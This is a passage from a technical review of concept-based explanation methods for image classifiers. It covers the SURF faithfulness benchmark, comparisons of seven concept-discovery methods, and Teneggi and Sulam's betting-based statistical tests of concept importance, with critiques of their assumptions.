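$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_x\sum_k |y_k-\hat y_k|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x\sum_k |p_k-\hat p_k| .$$

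The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes. For the zebra photograph in the first section, the network's logits are 4 for zebra, 2 for horse and 1 for okapi. Suppose an explanation lists 1 unit of stripes with an importance of 1.5 and 0.5 units of mane with an importance of 1. Ignoring the constants, the surrogate's zebra logit is 2. If the concepts for the other two classes give logits of 1 each, the logit error is (2 + 1 + 0)/3, or 1. The surrogate's probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, compared with the network's 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the probability error is 0.27. Both rank zebra first, so checking only whether their top predictions match would not reveal this error.

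Measuring a surrogate's error on both logits and probabilities helps because each measure makes up for a weakness of the other. Logit errors are harder to interpret because logits have no fixed scale, and an average over a hundred classes can hide a mistake on the class that matters. Probabilities depend mostly on the leading class, so a surrogate can have accurate probabilities and poor logits.

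### Checking the measures on known explanations

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja built three that can be clearly ranked by faithfulness. The perfect explanation is the network's own last layer, written as one vector and one importance per class. The second keeps these vectors but has random importances, and in the worst, both are random. They fine-tuned the network, a ResNet-50, on Caltech-101, which contains photographs in 101 object classes. The table shows the share of test images on which the surrogate matched the network's top prediction, followed by the probability error.

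| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's test | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ICE's test | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's test gives the perfect explanation a very poor score and the random one a very good score. For the random explanation, the perceptron's logits were off by 168 on average, although most of its top predictions were right. Training the perceptron to match the logits directly reduced this error to 1.72, and reduced the error for the perfect explanation from 1.97 to 0.54. But the perceptron then matched only 6% of top predictions for either explanation.

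A perceptron could reproduce the network exactly by multiplying each class's concept amount by a vector $z$ with $w_k\cdot z=\lVert w_k\rVert$ for all 101 classes. With 2,048 activations in the layer, such a vector exists unless the weight vectors are linearly dependent, so the 9% probably reflects failed training. If so, the test is still flawed, because its score depends on how well the perceptron trained as well as on the explanation.

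ICE's test doesn't detect random concept importances because it never uses the importances. SURF does detect them, with a probability error of 0.862. Its surrogate still matched 97.5% of the model's top predictions, so matching the top prediction is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Seven methods on one network

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven unsupervised methods, which find concepts in the activations without labelled examples. Each method found five concepts per class on the same ResNet-50. The sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a shared dictionary, here of 505 vectors, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

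| Method | Concepts | Importance scores | Top prediction matched | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Directions from a singular value decomposition | Gradients | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ConceptSHAP | Vectors trained to preserve accuracy | Shapley values | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CRAFT | Additive parts of image crops (NMF) | Sobol indices | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
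| ICE | Additive parts of activations (NMF) | TCAV scores | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | Groups of directions | Slopes of the logit | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, from segments found by SAM | Slopes of the logit | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A shared dictionary of vectors | Not stated | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

ICE looks nearly perfect when judged by its top predictions, but its surrogate puts 63% of the probability on the wrong classes. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about 20% of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

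Burger recommends comparing a surrogate with a trivial predictor, by dividing the surrogate's error by the trivial predictor's and subtracting the result from 1. With the fully random explanation (probability error 0.883) as the trivial predictor, the score is 0.78 for the sparse autoencoder, 0.57 for HU-MCD, 0.29 for ICE, 0.01 for CRAFT and below zero for CDISCO. The sparse autoencoder's error is therefore 78% lower than the random explanation's, while CRAFT has almost the same error as the random explanation and CDISCO has a larger one.

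Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. First, most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class, but SURF needs a logit for every class on every picture. The surrogate must, for example, calculate the zebra logit for a picture of a taxi using concepts learned from pictures of zebras. Second, few methods require their concepts to account for the whole logit. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do so only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation and that a user would never see.

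On InceptionV3 and VGG11, the sparse autoencoder again had the lowest probability error (0.226 and 0.567), but it matched only 72% of InceptionV3's top predictions and 62% of VGG11's. ICE matched 50% and 94%. In another task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages from photographs. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the transformer's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and the transformer's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

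Adding concepts did not reliably make explanations more faithful. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number grew, and both soon levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had reported an advantage based on a deletion test. In studies with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts.

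### Is the linear standard fair?

The units of the importance scores may explain part of the ranking. TCAV scores and Sobol indices lie between 0 and 1, and neither measures how much a concept adds to a logit. A surrogate that multiplies them by concept amounts may produce logits in the right proportions but of the wrong size. If the zebra photograph's surrogate logits were a tenth of the correct ones, at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability error would be 0.45. ICE and CRAFT also never give negative scores or amounts, so no concept can count against a class in SURF's formula.

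At the last layer, a concept adds its amount times its slope to the logit. For a method that rebuilds activations, the correct importance is therefore the slope $w_k\cdot v_{kj}$, where $v_{kj}$ is the concept's vector. With these slopes, SURF's surrogate would give the same logits as ICE's test, which rebuilds the activations and runs the head. Kumar and Ahuja used slopes for MCD and HU-MCD, but kept TCAV scores for ICE and Sobol indices for CRAFT. Some of ICE's error of 0.628 may therefore come from the TCAV scores rather than from its concept vectors.

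An evaluation of ICE's explanations should use TCAV scores because those are what its users see. But people probably use those scores to rank concepts, and few would try to calculate a logit from them. Reporting the error again after fitting one scaling constant per method would separate errors in the scores' overall scale from errors in their relative sizes.

The linear rule may also put ICE and CRAFT at a disadvantage. Both methods find the concept amounts by solving a constrained fitting problem, and the amounts aren't a linear function of the activations. Kumar and Ahuja think this worsens the errors on pictures from other classes. A slightly more flexible rule might still predict the logits well from these amounts, though it would be harder for a person to follow.

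SURF works only at the last layer, where the rest of the network is linear. Earlier layers would need a different surrogate, because concepts there affect the logits through further non-linear steps. Kumar and Ahuja leave this to future work. The gap is serious because analysts often place concept vectors in middle layers.

One alternative is to build the concepts into the network, as *FaCT* does. This makes its concept contributions exact at every layer it explains, without a surrogate. *FaCT* remains competitive on ImageNet, but the approach can't explain a network already trained in the usual way.

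### Faithful explanations and useful ones

SURF doesn't measure whether people understand an explanation, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing it with a study that does. CRAFT shows how far faithfulness and understanding can diverge. Fel and colleagues showed participants a classifier's predictions with explanations, then asked them to predict its answers on new pictures. For a husky-and-wolf classifier with a known bias, participants were right 94% of the time with CRAFT and 62% without explanations. For a leaf classifier, they were right 86% of the time with CRAFT and 75% without. For a classifier that confused two species of fox, they did worse with CRAFT (52%) than without explanations (60%).

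These were different networks from the one in the SURF benchmark, so the results don't contradict each other. Predicting which of two classes a network will choose is also much easier than reproducing 101 logits. An explanation that identifies the right cue can be enough for the easier task, whatever the scale of its importance scores. Because studies with people are slow, *ConSim*, by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, proposes replacing the people with an automated simulator that tries to predict the model's outputs from the explanation.

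### Why SURF cannot score CAVLI

CAVLI was not in the benchmark, and SURF can't be applied to it as it stands because CAVLI has no rule for calculating the class output from concepts. Shukla and colleagues give the user only two heatmaps and a Concept Dependency Score (CDS). A CDS of 0.47 for grassland is compatible with almost any buffalo probability. Adding up the scores of several concepts would not help, because a correlation multiplied by a slope is not a contribution to a logit.

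An analyst could still test the decision map, which is an ordinary LIME surrogate, by comparing its outputs with the classifier's on new masked copies of the image. A good match would support the map of important patches but not the claim about grassland. Shukla and colleagues checked for agreement with TCAV, but that doesn't test the grassland claim against the classifier's outputs either, because TCAV has no rule for predicting them.

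To be testable in this sense, CAVLI would need a formula that turns concept amounts into a class output. Without one, researchers could still ask people to predict the classifier's answers from the heatmaps and the CDS, as Schrouff and colleagues did with their own scores.

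## Testing concept importance statistically

A Concept Dependency Score of 0.2 doesn't show how often an irrelevant concept would score as high. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, replace such scores with hypothesis tests, and contrast their formal definitions of importance with CAVLI's "heuristics of gradient importance". The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, here that a concept is unimportant, and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely if it were true. The significance level $\alpha$, usually 5%, limits how often the analyst rejects a true null hypothesis.

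The tests treat images as random draws from a population. For a random image, let $H$ be the activations, $\hat Y$ the model's output for the class under study, and $Z_j = v_j\cdot H$ the amount of concept $j$, where $v_j$ is that concept's vector. Vision-language models such as CLIP can produce these vectors from a word or phrase, without example pictures.

### Three null hypotheses

The global hypothesis is that the output and the concept are independent:

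$$\hat Y \perp\!\!\!\perp Z_j .$$

If it is true, knowing how much of the concept an image contains gives no information about the output.

The global conditional hypothesis takes the other concepts on the analyst's list, $Z_{-j}$, into account:

$$\hat Y \perp\!\!\!\perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j} .$$

Dogs often appear with sticks, so a model's "dog" output may tend to be higher for pictures containing a stick. But once the amounts of "tail" and "paws" are known, "stick" may add no information about the output. The concept "stick" would then be globally important but not conditionally important.

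The local conditional hypothesis concerns one photograph, with concept amounts $z$. Let $S$ be a set of other concepts from the list. $\hat Y_S$ is the output for a random image with the same amounts of the concepts in $S$ as the photograph:

$$\hat Y_S = h_k(\tilde H_S), \qquad \tilde H_S \sim P(H \mid Z_S = z_S),$$

where $h_k$ is the head of the network, as before. The hypothesis is that matching concept $j$ as well leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged:

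$$\hat Y_{S\cup\{j\}} \overset{d}{=} \hat Y_S .$$

For a photograph of a dog with a stick, $S$ could contain only "tail". The analyst would compare outputs for images that match the photograph in the amount of tail with outputs for images that match it in the amounts of both tail and stick.

### A zero gradient is not independence

In a linear model with output $w\cdot H$, the conceptual sensitivity is $w\cdot v_j$. Teneggi and Sulam prove that even in this model, with three or more activations, zero sensitivity does not imply independence, and independence does not imply zero sensitivity. Two activations are enough to show both failures if the activations can have any length.

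Suppose the output is $H_1$ and the concept is $H_2$. The gradient is (1, 0) and the concept vector is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is zero. But if $H_1$ and $H_2$ have a correlation of 0.8 across images, images with more of the concept tend to have higher outputs. The output then depends statistically on the concept, even though a step along the concept vector would not change it.

For the opposite case, let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be jointly Gaussian with variances 1 and 2 and a covariance of −1. The output is again $H_1$, but the concept is $(H_1+H_2)/\sqrt2$. The sensitivity is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. Yet

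$$\operatorname{cov}\!\left(H_1, \tfrac{H_1+H_2}{\sqrt2}\right) = \frac{1-1}{\sqrt2} = 0,$$

and jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. One can write $H_2$ as $-H_1$ plus unrelated noise, so $H_1$ cancels out of the concept and only the noise remains.

The pattern vectors of Pahde and colleagues explain both cases. With the concept amount $Z$ in place of a yes-or-no label, the sensitivity of a linear output along the pattern vector is

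$$\frac{w\cdot\operatorname{cov}(H,Z)}{\operatorname{var}(Z)} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat Y, Z)}{\operatorname{var}(Z)} .$$

With unit variances, this is 0.8 in the correlated example and zero in the Gaussian one, so a gradient along the pattern vector would have agreed with the independence test in both cases.

However, it would not detect every kind of dependence. In their proof, Teneggi and Sulam use activations spread evenly over a sphere, where any two entries are uncorrelated but dependent, because a value near 1 for one forces the others towards 0. This dependence is weak in real layers. The correlation between two squared entries is $-1/(d-1)$ for $d$ activations, which is −0.5 for three activations but about −0.001 for the 768 activations in a large CLIP model.

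### Should correlation count as use?

Teneggi and Sulam placed coloured handwritten digits in a four-by-four grid and trained a ResNet18 to count each kind, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. They generated the images so that the number of red threes depended on other digits. An extra red three appeared 90% of the time if the number of orange threes multiplied by the number of green fives was at least three, and 10% of the time otherwise.

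Teneggi and Sulam then tested which digits affected the predicted number of red threes. The global test correctly detected no dependence on blue twos or purple sevens. The local test almost always identified green fives as important in images containing orange threes, but not in images without orange threes. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, highlighted only the red threes. They regard this as a weakness of heatmaps, since a user would not learn from them that the prediction depends on green fives.

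But a network that counts red threes this accurately probably bases its count on the red threes themselves. If so, erasing a green five from an image would not change the count. Grad-CAM would then correctly show which parts of an image the network uses, while the test correctly describes how the network's outputs vary across images.

Testing whether a classifier's output depends on a concept suits some purposes better than others. Someone checking whether a skin-lesion classifier gives systematically different outputs for people with darker skin may want to know about any dependence, whatever the mechanism. Someone who wants to know whether a cow classifier would still work on a beach needs to know what happens when the grass changes and the cow does not, and rejecting the hypothesis of independence does not show this.

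Conditioning helps if the feature the network uses is on the list of concepts. If a network recognises zebras only by their stripes, "savanna" is globally important because zebras live there, but conditionally unimportant given "stripes". Without "stripes" on the list, "savanna" may test as conditionally important too. This is the same problem of correlated concepts that *ICON decomposition* found in TCAV.

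Conditioning can also hide concepts that the network uses. If "stripes" and "mane" always appear in the same proportion, neither adds information once the other is known, so both look unimportant even if the network relies on both.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) measured both effects in a simulation with a small 32-unit DNA-sequence network. Its method, CUTTIE, tests whether units carry information about the true outcome, not the network's prediction. When irrelevant patterns had a correlation of 0.5 with relevant ones, testing units without conditioning eventually produced at least one false finding in nearly every run. CUTTIE's conditional tests kept the share of runs with a false finding close to 5%.

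When pairs of units detected patterns with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional tests needed at least 2,000 examples to find single units reliably. CUTTIE still located almost every pair, even in the smallest samples, because it groups similar units into a tree and tests whole groups before their members. An analyst could do the same with concepts by testing "stripes and mane" together before trying to separate them.

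CUTTIE can also partly distinguish informative units that the network uses from those it ignores. Tests on activations detected both kinds. Tests on relevance scores, which indicate how much each unit contributes to an output, detected only the informative units that the network used, except when it used a shortcut instead of an informative unit.

### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam run their tests as a betting game. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in every round:

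$$K_0 = 1, \qquad K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1+b_t\kappa_t).$$

The analyst must choose the fraction $b_t$ of wealth to stake before seeing the round's data. The payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and must average zero if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, wealth cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At the 5% level, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 20.

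The payoff comes from a comparison of real data with data that obey the null hypothesis. For the global test, the analyst takes two images and swaps their concept amounts. If the output is independent of the concept, the swapped pairs look just like the real ones. The payoff is

$$\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(\text{real}) - \rho_t(\text{swapped})\big),$$

where the function $\rho_t$, fitted to earlier rounds, gives higher values to data that resemble the real pairs more than the swapped ones. Under the null hypothesis, a gain and an equal loss are equally likely. If there is a dependence, $\rho_t$ gradually learns to recognise it and wealth grows.

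With a fixed stake of 0.4 and a payoff of 0.5 per round, wealth grows by 20% a round and reaches 20 in round 17. With a payoff of 0.1, it does not reach 20 until round 77. Strong dependences therefore tend to end the game sooner, and Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject. They point out that p-values would not provide such a ranking because they do not measure effect size. Stopping early also saves computation, since a conventional randomisation test would resample the whole dataset around a hundred times.

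The ranking should be interpreted with care, however, because the tests measure similarity with a kernel whose width adapts to the spread of the data. Multiplying every output by ten would therefore not change the rejection times. A concept that shifts the output by 0.01 can outrank one that shifts it by 0.3 if the smaller shift stands out more clearly from other variation. Teneggi and Sulam also note that their guarantees cover only false positives, not rejection times.

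In a simulation with three concepts and a known formula for the output, the tests kept false positives to the 5% level, and rejection became faster as the dependence grew stronger. Each test was repeated 100 times with up to 1,000 samples. With a linear kernel, the conditional test never detected the dependence, however strong it was, but it did with the more flexible radial basis function kernel.

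Testing 20 concepts creates more opportunities for false findings than testing one. Teneggi and Sulam therefore aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. With $m$ concepts, the $s$-th rejection requires a wealth of $m/(\alpha s)$. For 20 concepts at the 5% level, the threshold is 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second and about 133 for the third.

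The procedure accepts a concept if its wealth ever crossed the threshold, even if the wealth later fell, and the threshold depends on how many other concepts have already passed. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that, in a related procedure, using each test's highest wealth so far can push the false discovery rate above the guaranteed level $\alpha$. In an example with two true null hypotheses, the rate was about $1.08\alpha$. The same problem may affect the procedure used here.

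Teneggi and Sulam reject nothing until some concept reaches the strictest threshold. If every null hypothesis is true, the chance of this is at most $\alpha$, so that example does not apply directly. But their proof does not cover a mixture of true and false hypotheses when they pick the stopping times this way. The practical effect is probably small, since the rate stayed below $\alpha$ when Tavyrikov and colleagues simulated 200 hypotheses.

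*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the FDR guarantee can also fail if the data for different hypotheses are dependent and the decision to stop all the tests is based on all their results, unless a causal condition holds. Drawing fresh images independently in every round should avoid this problem, because one concept's past results then carry no information about another's next payoff.

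*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) selects concepts while limiting false discoveries. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the variables that serve as negative controls. Teneggi and Sulam later describe their control of false positives and false discoveries as unique to their framework, which overlooks this earlier work on false discoveries.

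### Testing a single photograph

The local test, called x-SKIT, comes closest to CAVLI's aim of explaining one prediction. To test "stripes" in a zebra photograph, with "grass" as the only concept in $S$, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the amounts of stripes and grass in the photograph.
2. Draw the activations of an image with a similar amount of grass.
3. Draw the activations of an image with similar amounts of both grass and stripes.
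4. Run the head of the network on both sets of activations to get two zebra outputs.
5. Bet that the two outputs come from different distributions, using what earlier rounds have shown about the difference.
6. Update the wealth, and repeat until it reaches 20 or the rounds run out.

To draw the activations, Teneggi and Sulam pick an image at random from a stored collection, favouring images whose amounts of the matched concepts are close to the photograph's. They then generate a full set of concept amounts near that image's and use the activations of the stored image whose amounts are closest. The head therefore receives only activations of real images, which avoids the off-manifold inputs that LIME and CAVLI create by masking patches.

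However, the test uses nothing about the photograph except its concept amounts. Two photographs with the same amounts of stripes and grass get the same result for the zebra output, apart from sampling noise, even if the network labels one a zebra and the other a horse. The test therefore shows how the network typically responds to images with these concept amounts, which may not explain its prediction for this photograph.

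The test is also two-sided, so it can reject the null hypothesis whether stripes raise or lower the zebra output. Like the CDS, it gives the same result for a concept vector and its reverse. The analyst can recover the direction of the effect by comparing the average outputs from steps 2 and 3.

### Results on photographs

Teneggi and Sulam applied the tests to eight vision-language models on three collections of photographs. They compared the global test (SKIT) and the global conditional test (c-SKIT) with a post-hoc concept bottleneck, whose concepts they ranked by the size of their weights. Agreement between the eight models' rankings can range from −1 to 1. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well the concepts a method selects match human annotations.

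| Photographs | Method | Agreement between models | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | SKIT | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| AwA2 | c-SKIT | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| AwA2 | Concept bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | SKIT | 0.51 | no annotations |
| Imagenette | c-SKIT | 0.54 | no annotations |
| Imagenette | Concept bottleneck | 0.45 | no annotations |
| Imagenette | x-SKIT, one concept matched | 0.59 | no annotations |
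| CUB (birds) | x-SKIT, one concept matched | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| CUB | x-SKIT, four concepts matched | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The AwA2 scores are less impressive than they look, because choosing attributes at random would give an F1 score of 0.5. For each of ten animals, each method picked its top ten attributes from a list of ten that the animal has and ten that it lacks. SKIT's score of 0.65 means that 6.5 of its top ten were present on average, compared with 5.7 for c-SKIT and 5.3 for the bottleneck.

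The annotations are also a doubtful standard, because an absent attribute can matter to a prediction. For example, stripes may well lower a model's "horse" output. The published attribute list for Dalmatians is also identical to the one for elephants, and includes tusks and tough skin. If this is not a printing error, one of the ten classes was tested against the wrong attributes.

In *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the version published at NeurIPS, Teneggi and Sulam explain that they used the top ten because most concepts had rejection rates above the significance level. Selecting concepts by statistical significance alone would therefore have excluded few of them.

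The F1 score of 0.93 on the bird photographs is much higher, but the design of the experiment may explain it. Teneggi and Sulam tested 14 attributes per photograph: seven that were present and especially common in the bird's species, and seven chosen at random from those that were absent. They used human annotations as the concept amounts and drew activations from photographs with matching annotations.

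Matching an attribute typical of puffins yields more photographs of puffins, and any accurate classifier will give those a higher "puffin" output, whichever cue it uses. Matching the absence of a random attribute usually changes the mix of species much less. Almost any accurate classifier would therefore be expected to produce a high score. This may also explain why the eight models agreed, since their average accuracy on these species was about 90%. A more informative experiment would use classifiers trained to rely on different cues, as De Santis and colleagues did.

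Imagenette has no concept annotations, so the researchers could only measure agreement there. The text of the NeurIPS version gives x-SKIT's rank agreement as 0.71, but its table gives 0.59; 0.71 is how often the models agreed on whether a concept was important. One example shows why local tests are useful. The bottleneck ranked "fishing" among the lowest concepts for the class "English springer", a breed of dog, but x-SKIT found it important for a photograph of a springer in water.

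Teneggi and Sulam call x-SKIT the first method to provide local explanations in terms of concepts, and they therefore did not compare it with other methods. But their paper cites CAVLI as earlier work on local concept importance. Comparing the two directly would have been useful, because neither has been shown to identify the concepts behind individual predictions of a network whose cues are known.

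### The objection to surrogate weights

Concept bottlenecks explain a network by replacing it with a simpler model. Teneggi and Sulam object that the simpler model's weights describe only that model. The bottleneck was also less accurate than the original network, at 95.1% against 99.5% on AwA2 and 95.9% against 99.0% on Imagenette. Teneggi and Sulam's tests use the original network's outputs without replacing the network.

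The objection is strong against Teneggi and Sulam's own bottleneck, which, as they acknowledge, predicts the true label and not the network's output. It is weaker against a surrogate such as U-ACE, which predicts the network's outputs, so an analyst can check how well its predictions match them. Teneggi and Sulam did not test a surrogate of this kind.

They also present the ability to explain nonlinear classifiers as an advantage, but only the synthetic experiments support this, because all the experiments on photographs used a linear head.

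A surrogate's weights also have a size and a sign, whereas rejecting a null hypothesis only establishes that some dependence exists. The conditional tests still need an auxiliary model, in this case a sampler that imitates how concepts occur together. If the sampler is wrong, the test can be wrong too, and its result will not show the error.

### How much depends on the sampler

Tests of this kind have to assume something about the data's distribution. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* cites a proof that for continuous data, no conditional independence test can both limit false positives under every distribution and detect any dependence better than chance. Teneggi and Sulam assume they can sample a concept's amount from its true distribution given the other concepts. They knew this distribution exactly in both synthetic experiments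 but had to estimate it for the photographs in AwA2 and Imagenette, so their evidence that the tests limit false positives does not cover those two datasets.

For c-SKIT, the sampler gives more weight to stored images that resemble the current one on the other 19 concepts. Teneggi and Sulam set the weights so that about 2,000 images effectively contribute to each draw, roughly a fifth of Imagenette's 9,469 training images.

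A fifth is a close match on one concept but a very loose one on 19. Suppose the concepts are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. If the sampler has to match only one concept, the amounts of that concept in the current and drawn images have a correlation of about 0.97. If it has to match 19, the correlation for each concept falls to about 0.28. Real concepts overlap, which makes matching easier.

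A loose match can create false positives. Suppose a network uses only stripes, and savanna has a correlation of 0.6 with stripes. Savanna is then conditionally unimportant, and an accurate sampler would preserve this correlation when drawing savanna amounts. With the loose match above, the correlation falls to roughly 0.15. The resampled data then differ visibly from the real data, so with enough rounds the test will reject a true null hypothesis.

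The local test can avoid this by conditioning on only one or two concepts, but most correlated concepts then remain uncontrolled, which makes it easier to mistake a correlated concept for one the classifier uses. Conditioning on many concepts makes the sampler less reliable. Teneggi and Sulam suggest modern generative models as better samplers, which might ease this trade-off.

They recommend testing a list of about 20 concepts, partly because people struggle to understand longer explanations and partly because sampling is easier with fewer concepts. But a short list is more likely to omit the feature that the network uses. Adding or removing a concept can also change the conditional result for every other concept, so an analyst should report the whole list along with the findings.

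All three tests take the concept vectors as given. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that a concept may be poorly represented in the network's activations. If the vector for "savanna" partly measures stripes, the test may correctly find that the output depends on $Z_{\text{savanna}}$, but a reader may wrongly conclude that it depends on savanna. The 5% error rate does not include this mistake.

Even a meaningless vector would probably pass the global test with enough images, because the output and the concept amount are both functions of the same activations, and two such functions are rarely exactly independent. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, significance tests for concepts typically check whether the concepts carry more information than randomly sampled ones, which is stricter than testing for independence. An analyst could apply that standard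 here by running the same test on a few hundred random vectors and reporting a concept only if its test rejects sooner than nearly all the random vectors' tests.
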